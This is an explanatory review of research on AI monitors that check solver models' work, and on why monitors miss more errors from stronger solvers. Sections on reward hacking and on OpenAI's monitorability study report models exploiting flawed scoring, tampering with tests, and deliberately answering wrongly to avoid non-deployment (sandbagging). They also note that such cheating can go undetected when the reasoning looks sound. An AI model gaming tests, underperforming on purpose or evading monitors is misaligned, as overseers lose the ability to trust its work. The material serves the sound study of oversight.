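To measure detection on the same problems for every solver, the researchers kept only problems that each of the 15 solvers had got wrong at least once. For each problem, they drew one wrong solution per solver. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. They used the same method for correct solutions, on problems that every solver had got right at least once.

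The detection rate fell substantially as solvers became more capable. In the paper's mathematics example, described earlier, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors but 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly all the monitors showed the same general pattern in all three subject areas. Monitors usually accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, approaching 100% for the strongest solvers. A user would therefore see few false alarms on a strong solver's work and might conclude that the monitor was working well, even though it was missing most of the errors.

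Zhou and colleagues repeated the test under other conditions:

- Two monitors, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Their detection rates also fell as solvers improved, although apparently not as far as those of the ordinary monitors. They caught more errors on easier problems, which the ordinary monitors did not reliably do.
- Qwen3-235B, which has more than three times as many parameters as the largest of the original open models, showed the same downward trend in mathematics.
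- Qwen2.5-72B received two different instructions for checking mathematics. One told it to go through the solution step by step, and the other encouraged it to solve the problem itself before judging. Detection still fell with solver capability under both.
- GPT-4o checked solutions to 181 mathematics problems of similar difficulty, which the solvers got right 70% to 80% of the time on average. Its detection rate fell sharply as solvers became stronger, while its acceptance of correct work rose only modestly.

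The last test makes it less likely that the trend comes from differences in problem difficulty. The four tests also show that the decline appears with more than one prompt and with monitors that take longer to answer. Zhou and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### Size, capability and shared training

The fall from 68% to 17% occurred even though the monitor, Qwen2.5-72B, has more parameters than either solver. Making the monitor larger than the solver therefore does not by itself prevent the decline, and the fall does not prove that small monitors cannot check large solvers. The monitor also missed errors in solutions to some problems it could solve itself, including a wrong solution by GPT-4o to a problem about the sum of two primes.

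The larger solver, Qwen3-32B, has four times as many parameters as the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, but it is also newer and comes from a different developer. Zhou and colleagues ordered the solvers by pass rate, so their results show an effect of capability. A larger solver is usually more capable than a smaller one from the same family, which may make its errors harder to catch, but a newer solver could pose the same problem without being larger.

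A change in training can make a model's errors harder to catch even when its number of parameters stays the same. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) followed Tulu3.1-8B through successive stages of training. Three lightweight commercial models judged its answers, once from the answer alone and once with the explanation. On school arithmetic problems, after Tulu had learned to imitate example answers, its explanations led the judges to reject 71.7% of the wrong answers they had accepted without an explanation. After a further stage, in which Tulu learned from preferences between pairs of answers, the judges rejected only 60.2%. A change in size cannot explain this drop, though some of it may have occurred because the model failed on different problems at the two stages.

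The monitor and the stronger solver in the 68%-to-17% comparison are both Qwen models. Models from one developer may share training data and make similar mistakes, and a monitor may favour text that resembles its own. This could make the drop larger than it would be for an unrelated monitor. But the shared model family cannot explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o and most monitors from other families also caught fewer errors as solvers improved.

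Wrong answer keys may contribute too, since a problem that all 15 solvers appear to fail may be one whose key is wrong. But suppose that Qwen2.5-72B really caught 68% of both solvers' errors. For the measured rate to fall to 17%, at least three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct solutions:

0.17 = 0.68 − m(0.68 − f), so m = 0.51 / (0.68 − f) ≥ 0.75,

where m is the share of mismarked solutions and f is the false alarm rate. Each problem supplied only one error per solver, so about three quarters of the problems would need a wrong key or a marking error. That is hard to believe of problems selected merely because every solver failed them at least once in 64 attempts.

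Leniency is harder to rule out, because the monitors accepted more of the stronger solvers' solutions whether those solutions were right or wrong. They gave no confidence scores, so it is unclear how many of the missed errors a stricter threshold would have caught. Without a stricter threshold, anyone using such a monitor still gets less information about which solutions are wrong. Even if its false alarm rate had dropped from 30% to zero, the gap between the share of errors it caught and its false alarm rate would have narrowed from 38 percentage points to 17.

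These exact numbers are not a reliable guide to other pairs of models. Zhou and colleagues chose the 68% and 17% as an illustration, and the decline varied among monitors. Roytburg and colleagues' results for natural errors, described earlier, also include exceptions. For example, Phi-3-Mini caught most of DeepSeek-R1's errors on competition mathematics, even though DeepSeek-R1 was one of the most accurate solvers. A solver's high accuracy is therefore a warning that its errors may be hard to catch, but it doesn't reliably predict the detection rate.

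### When the monitor looks for cheating

Some researchers have asked whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour, which is a different task from finding mistakes. One kind is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a scoring flaw in its training to earn a high score without doing the task. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced such flaws into training on mathematics and programming. The trained models often wrote reasoning that looked sound and did not mention the flaw.

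In an appendix, the researchers compared three monitors, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, on eight models that had learned to exploit the scoring in mathematics. Larger monitors did better in every case, although going from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped little. Exploitation by stronger models was harder to detect. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models' better reasoning, which gives a monitor less to flag.

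In one of the mathematics experiments, the monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the text as evidence of cheating. A model that reasons more competently would therefore be harder to catch, even if it didn't try to hide its cheating. This makes the result more closely related to the work on mistakes than the difference in subject suggests.

The evidence is still limited. Wang and colleagues report F1, which depends partly on how common exploits are in the sample. They also tested their largest monitor, at 72B, only on much smaller models, so their worry about a monitor that is no stronger than the model it checks is an extrapolation from this trend.

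### Why longer reasoning can be easier to monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by Guan, Wang and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2025, appears to show the opposite. It found that models became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, which usually also makes them more capable. The paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a test, whether a user's opinion swayed its answer, or whether it used a certain theorem.

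The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds. In the first kind, they could tell from the outcome what the model had done, and the monitor had to find evidence of it in the reasoning. For example, if the model's program passed tests that no legitimate program could pass, the model must have tampered with them. In the second, they changed the prompt and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had influenced the answer. In the third, they used mathematics and physics problems with a few known solution methods, and the monitor had to recognize which one the model had used.

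Guan and colleagues scored monitors by multiplying two rates, the share of cases with the property that the monitor identified and the share of cases without it that the monitor cleared. Random guessing therefore scores 0.25. In the third group of evaluations, they used only the first rate because they had no reliable examples of a model that had not used any of the known methods.

Evaluations that change the prompt need an extra step because nobody can directly see what influenced an answer. Suppose a model picks option D on 25% of attempts at a question, and on 85% when the prompt adds that a professor recommends D. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or about 71% of the D answers, but no one can tell which ones. The researchers therefore gave the monitor full marks for sensitivity if it attributed at least 71% of the D answers to the hint. By contrast, an expert can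 label a mathematical error by checking the step itself, without knowing what caused it.

To study the effect of size, the researchers trained a family of models with different amounts of computing in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The largest amount was 100 times the smallest. Models pretrained with more computing were also larger, with more and wider layers. All of them then received reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it writes before answering, and compared models at points where they performed equally well on standard tests.

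Larger models might be expected to be harder to monitor, because a larger network does more computation for each token and so can do more of its reasoning internally before anything appears in the text. In general, a small model that reasoned at length could come close to the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model takes more computing, because its answers are longer, and may sacrifice a little capability. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a "monitorability tax".

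Unlike Zhou and colleagues' comparison, this one separates size from capability. However, the smaller model also wrote more, so the benefit may come from longer reasoning, smaller size or both. OpenAI trained each model only once, and a medium-sized model did not fit the trend well, possibly because of chance variation between training runs. The capability tests also covered the same subjects as the training, so choosing a smaller model could sacrifice more capability on unfamiliar tasks.

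Other parts of the study support the link between monitorability and the length of a model's reasoning. OpenAI's researchers measured monitorability during two large reinforcement-learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip midway through the second run. These changes largely followed the amount of reasoning the models wrote. The researchers also asked a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. The monitor's predictions improved when it could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, particularly if the original reasoning had been brief.

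These results are consistent with those of Zhou and colleagues, because misbehaviour and mistakes appear differently in the text. To cheat, a model often has to work out how, and the more it writes, the more likely it is to mention the plan. In one evaluation, the prompt stated that developers would not deploy the model if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. One response included the words "So choose C to be wrong", which are easy to detect. A model that makes an honest mistake has no plan to mention. It writes the false step as though it were true, so the monitor has to work out that the step is false.

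In another response from the same evaluation, the model picked a wrong answer without revealing any intention to fail, and the researchers could not tell whether it had done so on purpose or by mistake. A monitor for mistakes should flag both responses, whereas a monitor for misbehaviour should flag only deliberate failures. In the mathematics and physics evaluations, the researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so a high score there does not measure how well a monitor finds errors.

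Longer reasoning could help or hinder a monitor that looks for mistakes. It may include steps a shorter solution would leave out, which might explain why Roytburg and colleagues found the errors of some verbose solvers relatively easy to catch. But it also gives the monitor more to check, and He and colleagues found that monitors did worse on longer texts. OpenAI's results are therefore a reason to let a solver reason at length when the concern is misbehaviour, but they do not show that a small monitor will catch more of the solver's mistakes.

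### Which models researchers have tested

Zhou and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025. Their strongest open solvers were from the Qwen3 generation, and their only closed solver was GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues' study is the closest to a replication with newer models. It compares three open models with seven or eight billion parameters against Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4, on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks in mathematics and factual knowledge.

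The judges were GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Zhu and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without an explanation. For each group, they calculated how often the judge was correct once it had the explanation, and they averaged the four results equally. Like balanced accuracy, this gives right and wrong answers equal weight, but it also roughly accounts for some answers being easier to assess than others.

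On all five benchmarks, the most accurate solvers tended to have some of the lowest scores, and the gap came mainly from wrong answers. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' main finding, although the measure differs and the judges saw only the explanation shown to the user, not any hidden reasoning. The result for strong solvers may also depend on few errors. A solver that is right 95% of the time makes only ten errors on 200 questions, yet the two groups of wrong answers make up half the score. Zhu and colleagues also cite Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), who found no correlation between a model's accuracy and how easily others could verify its chain of thought.

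The judges are a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for human readers. In a test with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition mathematics problems, the judges' verdicts agreed moderately well with the students' when both saw the explanations. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answers and 80.9% when they also saw the explanations, so the explanations did not help them overall.

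The following table lists the models in the main comparisons and what happened as solvers became more capable.

| Study | Solvers | Monitors | Task for the monitor | Effect of a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Five OpenAI models from 2022 or earlier | The same five | Find flaws in summaries | Harder with a fixed critic |
| Zhou and colleagues | 15 models, up to the Qwen3 generation | The same 15, Qwen3-235B and two reasoning monitors | Find wrong solutions | Harder for nearly all monitors |
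| Wang and colleagues | Small and medium open models trained to exploit flawed scoring | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 72B) | Detect reward hacking | Harder |
| Guan and colleagues | OpenAI models up to GPT-5 Thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a DeepSeek model | OpenAI models only | Detect misbehaviour and other properties | Easier when the solver reasons for longer |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Eleven open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K2-Thinking | Phi-3-Mini, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.2-1B | Find natural and injected errors | Mixed |
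| Zhu and colleagues | Seven models, including Grok-4 | GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Judge answers from explanations | Harder, mainly on wrong answers |

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) studies more recent open models, with Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B monitoring Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small 3.2-24B. It tests whether training can make a model's reasoning more revealing when something in the prompt has changed, not whether a stronger solver's mistakes are harder to catch.

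No comparison in the table includes a solver as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5, a newer monitor, did well in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, but that result covers one set of solutions and does not show how the detection rate would change with a stronger solver. Anyone using a current monitor with a current solver will need to measure the rates for that pair.

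## Why the errors of larger models are harder to spot

How an operator should respond when a monitor misses more of a strong solver's errors depends on the cause. A better prompt may help if the monitor could have found the errors but didn't check the reasoning properly, but no prompt can supply knowledge that the monitor lacks. Researchers have some evidence for five explanations, and more than one may be true.

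### Easy errors disappear first

The simplest explanation is that better solvers stop making the mistakes that are easiest to catch. Suppose two solvers each write 1,000 solutions to the same problems, and a monitor catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 30% of mistaken assumptions, no matter which solver made them.

| | Weak solver | Strong solver |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slips (90% caught) | 300 | 15 |
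| Mistaken assumptions (30% caught) | 100 | 85 |
| All errors | 400 | 100 |
| Expected number caught | 300 | 39 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 39% |

The detection rate falls from 75% to 39% because the strong solver no longer makes most of the slips, not because any error has become subtler. The monitor also misses fewer errors in total, 61 instead of 100, so a lower detection rate does not by itself mean that more errors get through.

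This effect can persist when solvers are compared on matched problems, because two solvers may fail the same problem for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues found a decline on matched problems that harder problems alone can't explain, but a change in the mix of errors on each problem could.

Scale reduces some hallucinations in computer code much more than others. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on programming requests that they should have refused or corrected. On requests involving well-known theoretical impossibilities, the hallucination rate fell from 0.84 for models of up to 7 billion parameters to 0.32 for those of 80 billion or more. But scale barely helped models recognize when a plausible, correctly spelled name did not refer to anything published. In one comparison, the larger model hallucinated on such names at a rate of 0.80 and the smaller one at 0.79. The one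 clear exception was MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, at 0.31. A reviewer can dismiss a famous impossibility from general knowledge but usually has to look up a plausible name, so the errors that remain are probably harder to check.

More direct evidence that plausible errors are harder to detect comes from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), in which a model judged wrong answers that it had not written. Some were easy to confuse with the right answer and others were unrelated to it. The paper reports d′, which measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones regardless of how strict it is. The score was 5.08 for unrelated answers, 3.07 for answers fairly easy to tell apart from the right one, and 2.57 for the hardest. For the model's own mistakes it was 1.78. If a judge accepts wrong answers at the same rate as it rejects right ones, a d′ of 5.08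 means it catches over 99% of wrong answers and rejects under 1% of right ones, while a d′ of 1.78 means it catches 81% of wrong answers and rejects 19% of right ones.

*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) reports that larger models hallucinated less, but that their remaining hallucinations were harder for detectors to catch. The paper's measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, exaggerates the second effect because, like F1, it tends to fall as errors become rarer. The paper incorrectly states that this measure does not depend on how often the model hallucinates.

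If the mix of errors fully explained the difficulty, a monitor would catch each kind of error equally often in weak and strong solutions. Roytburg and colleagues' experiment with injected errors comes close to testing this. Phi-3-Mini caught injected errors about equally often in solutions from GPT-OSS-120B and the much smaller Qwen3-4B, but it caught far fewer of the larger model's natural errors. The difficulty therefore seems to lie mainly in the errors and not in the text around them. This is consistent with a change in the mix, but a strong solver might also make subtler errors of every kind. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to sort natural errors by kind and compare detection rates within each kind.

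### Stronger solvers are internally consistent

Zhou and colleagues suggest that strong solvers carry an early mistake through coherently, whereas weak ones contradict themselves. Their example is a competition problem in which Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The question is how likely the sum is to be even. There are 36 equally likely pairs:

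- In 1 pair, both choose 2, and the sum is even.
- In 10 pairs, one chooses 2 and the other an odd prime, and the sum is odd.
- In 25 pairs, both choose odd primes, and the sum is even.

The answer is therefore 26/36. Llama-3.1-8B listed all three cases and correctly described the second as giving an odd sum. It then added the probabilities of all three, got 1, and concluded that an odd sum was impossible. The monitor, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the wrongly included case, worked out the correct answer, and rejected the solution.

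GPT-4o made a different mistake on the same problem. It wrote that because 2 is the only even prime, both numbers must be odd for the sum to be even, which overlooks the case in which both people choose 2. The rest of its solution followed from that claim, and the same monitor accepted the solution. The monitor's explanation repeated the false step, adding that choosing 2 would make the sum odd "if the other number is odd". That condition excludes the case GPT-4o had missed, but the monitor did not go on to consider that case.

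The monitor could evidently solve this problem, since it had done so while checking Llama-3.1-8B's solution. It had a reason to recalculate then because Llama's solution contradicted itself, but nothing in GPT-4o's solution gave it a reason to do so. Comparing two parts of a solution is enough to find a contradiction, but to catch a false step that the solver applies consistently, the monitor has to check it against the problem or redo the work.

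Inconsistent solutions also give the monitor more than one chance. If an error leaves n separate signs, and the monitor notices each with probability p independently of the others, the probability that it notices at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.3, the monitor catches 30% of errors that leave one sign and 76% of those that leave four.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Zhou and colleagues chose the primes problem as an illustration and did not count how often each solver contradicted itself. The explanation would be wrong if strong solvers' faulty solutions contained as many contradictions as those of weak solvers, or if monitors caught consistent and contradictory versions of the same mistake equally often.

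Research on long factual answers partly supports this. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) finds that one fabricated claim makes the next claim more likely to be fabricated too, by a factor that grows with model size from 1.08 to 1.71. Between fabrications, the models often showed little uncertainty despite a high risk of error. This would be expected if larger models build more on their earlier mistakes. But a chain of fabrications also gives a monitor more false statements to catch, so the result doesn't show that such answers are harder to check overall.

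Monitors can also accept a flawed solution because they have repaired it themselves. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) examined proofs that small monitors had wrongly accepted. In some cases the monitor had filled a gap with its own argument and then approved the repaired proof without mentioning the gap. A proof with one gap in an otherwise sound argument is presumably easier to repair than one that contradicts itself.

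The monitors could have found many of these missed errors. With the strictest prompt in the study, which told them to be extremely sceptical, they correctly identified 108 of 140 errors. If the errors had simply been too difficult for small models, changing the prompt would not have helped so much. The count does not include false alarms, though, and a sceptical prompt is likely to produce more of them.

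### The kinds of error change

A solver's remaining errors may also be of kinds that are inherently hard to see. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates each step of a solution into a logic program and tests whether the step follows from what came before. The system searches for a case where the problem's conditions and all the earlier statements are true but the new claim is false. In the primes problem, for example, both people choosing 2 is a counterexample to GPT-4o's claim that both numbers must be odd. Because a bad translation could look like bad reasoning, the system translates each step in two ways and compares the results.

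Cui and colleagues used this system to sort the errors of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The two smallest models often made arithmetic mistakes and left out necessary premises. GPT-OSS-20B made relatively few arithmetic mistakes, and more of its errors involved invented rules or confusion between different types of object. Most monitors tested on DeltaBench were best at spotting calculation errors, so the average detection rate would fall if these made up a smaller share of the errors.

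Invented rules may be particularly hard for a small monitor to detect. The monitor can check a sum from the numbers on the page, but if it hasn't learned the relevant theorem, it can't easily tell whether the solver has misstated the theorem or made up a rule.

The results give only relative frequencies, so they do not show that larger models invent more rules. If 5 of a smaller model's 100 errors are invented rules, and 4 of a larger model's 20 are, the share rises from 5% to 20% while the number falls. The shift could therefore be another result of easy errors disappearing. The four models also came from three developers, which makes size hard to separate from training, and the largest had only 20 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues also did not measure how often an ordinary monitor catches each kind of error.

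Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did measure this in *Critical or Compliant?*, though in a very different setting. They took 400 short scenarios, each with an image and a moral question, and had GPT-4V write a sound chain of reasoning for each. They then changed some chains by removing an essential step, reversing a claim so that it contradicted an earlier one, or adding a detail that was not in the image or text. Each of 800 people read one chain and said whether it contained an error. Six models that can read images did the same task.

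| Error in the reasoning | People who noticed it | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the unchanged chains, so they were only about 24 percentage points more likely to flag an omission than to raise a false alarm. When Park and colleagues repeated the check five times on a smaller set of chains, models correctly identified contradictions every time, but 58% of omissions went undetected in all five runs. Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to find an omission they have to work out what the argument needed and notice that it is missing.

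How much of this is inability depends heavily on the prompt. Park and colleagues compared three:

| Instruction to the monitor | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Check for the three kinds of error, with definitions | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Also check for a missing premise | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

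Defining the errors raised detection of omissions by 48 percentage points without increasing false alarms, so the monitor had been missing many errors it could recognize. When told to look specifically for missing premises, it caught another 11% of omissions, but its false alarm rate rose by 30 points and it caught fewer of the other errors. The gap between the detection rate for omissions and the false alarm rate was 11 points with the first prompt, 59 with the second and 40 with the third. The second prompt was best by this measure, but its advantage depends on the operator knowing in advance which kinds of error to define.

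Confident wording may also hide errors. People reported errors in 50.4% of chains written in hedged language and 40.5% of those written confidently. These averages appear to include chains without errors, so some of the difference may come from fewer false alarms on confident chains. Park and colleagues did not test whether more capable models write more confidently.

The detection test used only injected errors, and people can disagree about which steps a moral argument needs. Readers may have accepted some omissions because the missing step seemed too obvious to state. Omissions in mathematics or science could be harder or easier to spot.

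It is also unclear whether larger models omit more. When Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning, omissions were the most common error in every model, and were especially frequent in the closed models. Cui and colleagues, however, found that omitted premises were more common in small models. The two studies used different tasks and different tests for an omission, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but they do not show that omissions generally increase with size.

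A third study gives some support to each side. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) gave nine models 2,417 multi-step questions. In one test, the models received the steps and had to draw a graph of which depended on which. The two 8B models left out the link to the final question in more than 45% of cases, partly because they copied the format of an example in the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B's most common mistake, found in 19.2% of its graphs, was replacing a necessary link with a shortcut, often from an early step directly to the final question. The resulting arguments looked complete but were missing part of their structure.

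A monitor might miss such a shortcut. But it occurred in fewer than 8% of graphs from each of the six other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it looks more like a trait of one model than a consequence of size. In another test, the models had to write the steps themselves. Writing too few was the most common problem for both Qwen3-8B (38.6% of questions) and Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on (20.7%). The more capable model left out less, as in Cui and colleagues' results.

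### Some errors recur in every attempt

A common way to check an answer without a separate monitor is to ask the solver the same question several times. If its answers differ, at least one must be wrong, and the solver is probably unsure. This check misses self-consistent errors, in which the solver gives the same wrong answer every time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted these errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, using questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of school science questions. For each question, the researchers first had the model answer by choosing the most probable token at every step. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more with some randomness. They counted the error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing, which a language model judged by testing whether each answer implied the other. The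 table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Solver | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
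| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

The largest model in each family made more self-consistent errors than the smallest, while other errors fell sharply as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors peaked at 7 or 8 billion parameters and then declined somewhat or levelled off, but their share of all errors rose with each increase in model size in both families. The smallest models may have made fewer self-consistent errors partly because they knew so little that their wrong guesses varied.

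Some of these errors probably come from misconceptions in the training data. One model kept answering aluminium instead of magnesium when asked for the lightest widely used structural metal. The same mistake appears in blogs and informal articles. Another model confused a new moon with a full moon. The researchers could not confirm the causes without access to the training data.

Semantic entropy is a typical check based on repeated sampling. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates

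H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings, H is log 2, or about 0.69. If all ten mean the same thing, H is zero, the lowest possible value. A self-consistent error will therefore usually get the same score as an answer the solver knows perfectly well. Drawing more samples can expose errors that only seemed consistent, but it can't help with an error that the solver practically always makes.

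Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other detectors on four solvers with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the other detectors used the average probability of the tokens in the answer, and some used the solver's response when asked whether its answer was true. Others were probes, small classifiers trained to recognize errors from the solver's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The table gives the range of AUC scores across the four solvers and two datasets, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

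| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the solver whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe of the solver | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes of the solver and a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, since the researchers had selected errors on which the samples agreed. Its score can even fall below 0.5, because the solver's correct answers sometimes vary more than its self-consistent errors do. The other detectors also did worse, which is more informative. Tan and colleagues point out that an answer a model gives repeatedly is likely to have a high probability, so token probability is a poor warning sign too.

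The last row shows their remedy, a cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the solver's answer, and another small classifier judges the answer from that model's hidden states. The final score is

(1 − λ) × solver's probe score + λ × second model's probe score,

with the weight λ, between 0 and 1, chosen on separate validation data. The method takes advantage of the fact that models often have different self-consistent errors. Of those made by Qwen2.5-7B, no other model in the comparison repeated more than 28.7% on either dataset.

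A second model can help detect errors even if it is smaller than the solver. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, a probe of the solver's own hidden states scored 0.825. Adding Llama-3.2-3B raised this to 0.845, and adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. A probe of Llama-3.2-3B alone scored 0.813, so its hidden states were almost as informative as those of the model that wrote the answers. But these probes need labelled examples and access to the models' internal computations, and the results do not show that the small model would have found the errors by reading and commenting on the answers.

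A large model's hidden states can contain a strong signal of error even when a reader of its solution might not notice anything wrong. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.977 for a probe that distinguishes right from wrong reasoning in a 72B model. Scores were lower for some smaller models, including 0.669 at 7B and 0.762 at 14B. The study did not separate self-consistent errors from others, so the high score doesn't show that probes of large models avoid the weakness that Tan and colleagues found.

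Tan and colleagues' questions had short factual answers, so their counts may not apply to long calculations. A solver that repeats a calculation may make a slip in one attempt and avoid it in the next, but a false belief about a theorem could recur in every attempt. If strong solvers' wrong answers to reasoning problems varied across attempts as much as weak solvers' do, self-consistent errors would do little to explain why monitors miss more of the strong solvers' mistakes.

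### When the monitor solves the problem itself

A monitor can avoid being swayed by a solution's reasoning if it solves the problem independently and compares the answers. This works when the monitor can solve the problem, but otherwise it may reject correct work for not matching the monitor's own wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues found examples of this on hard problems. In one, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The problem is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, including two of the colour she gave him. Returning either of those two restores the bags, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly. GPT-4o, acting as monitor, wrongly counted only one of the two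 balls as restoring the bags, calculated 1/5, and rejected the solution.

On multiple-choice questions, this strategy can be worse than judging at random. Suppose there are three options and the monitor always picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct solution, because its answer never matches. It will also accept half of the wrong solutions, assuming that the solver and monitor each choose evenly and independently between the two wrong options. With a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 100%, its balanced accuracy is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25.

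More generally, suppose there are k options and the monitor solves the problem with probability q. It accepts a correct solution only when it gets the right answer, which has probability q. It rejects a wrong solution whenever it gets the right answer, and also when it picks a different wrong option from the solver. Its balanced accuracy is

q + (1 − q)(k − 2) / (2(k − 1)).

For three options this simplifies to 0.25 + 0.75q. If the monitor solves 20% of the problems, its balanced accuracy is 0.40. Balanced accuracy is below 0.5 whenever q is less than 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing. This can easily happen on problems selected because most models fail them. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 0.5 on hard questions in ordinary-language reasoning, where their solvers succeeded less than 30% of the time on average and some questions had three options.

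The effect is much smaller with ten options, where the formula gives a balanced accuracy of at least 0.44 even if the monitor never finds the right answer. In open-ended mathematics, two independent wrong answers rarely match, so the monitor would reject nearly all wrong solutions and its balanced accuracy would be about 0.5 or higher. Its main weakness would be false alarms. Zhou and colleagues found no below-chance scores in mathematics or on their ten-option questions.

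Comparing answers therefore better explains why monitors reject correct solutions to hard problems than why they miss strong solvers' errors. In mathematics, a monitor that compared answers would detect errors at a high rate however capable the solver was, unless it tended to make the same mistakes. In Zhou and colleagues' study, detection fell as solvers became more capable, so monitors apparently often followed the solver's argument instead of relying on their own answer, as Qwen2.5-72B did with GPT-4o's solution to the primes problem. Encouraging Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before judging did not prevent the decline, so an operator can't assume that a monitor given this instruction will check the solution independently.

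## Choosing the monitor's size and model family

An operator whose monitor misses too many errors can try a more capable monitor or one from a different model family than the solver's. (A family is a set of models, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3, that one developer releases in several sizes.) More capable monitors are usually better, but the improvement is smallest on very hard problems and on the errors of strong solvers, where operators most need help. Monitors from a different family tend to miss fewer errors than monitors from the solver's own family. However, more capable models share more of their mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

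### What a more capable monitor adds

Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over all problems, a model's balanced accuracy as a monitor rose almost linearly with its pass rate. The pattern changed when they grouped problems by difficulty, which they defined as the average pass rate of their 15 models.

| Average pass rate on the problems | Balanced accuracy as monitors became more capable |
|---|---|
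| 10–30% (hard) | In mathematics, it rose at first and then levelled off at about 0.65. In the other two subject areas, it stayed flat. |
| 40–50% (medium) | It rose steadily. |
| 80–90% (easy) | It rose steadily until monitors could solve about 90% of the problems. Beyond that point, monitors with nearly equal pass rates differed widely. |

Qwen3-32B's results in mathematics show all three patterns. On problems with an average pass rate of 20–30%, it solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. On medium problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, only slightly above the 0.7 of a model that solved about half. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1.

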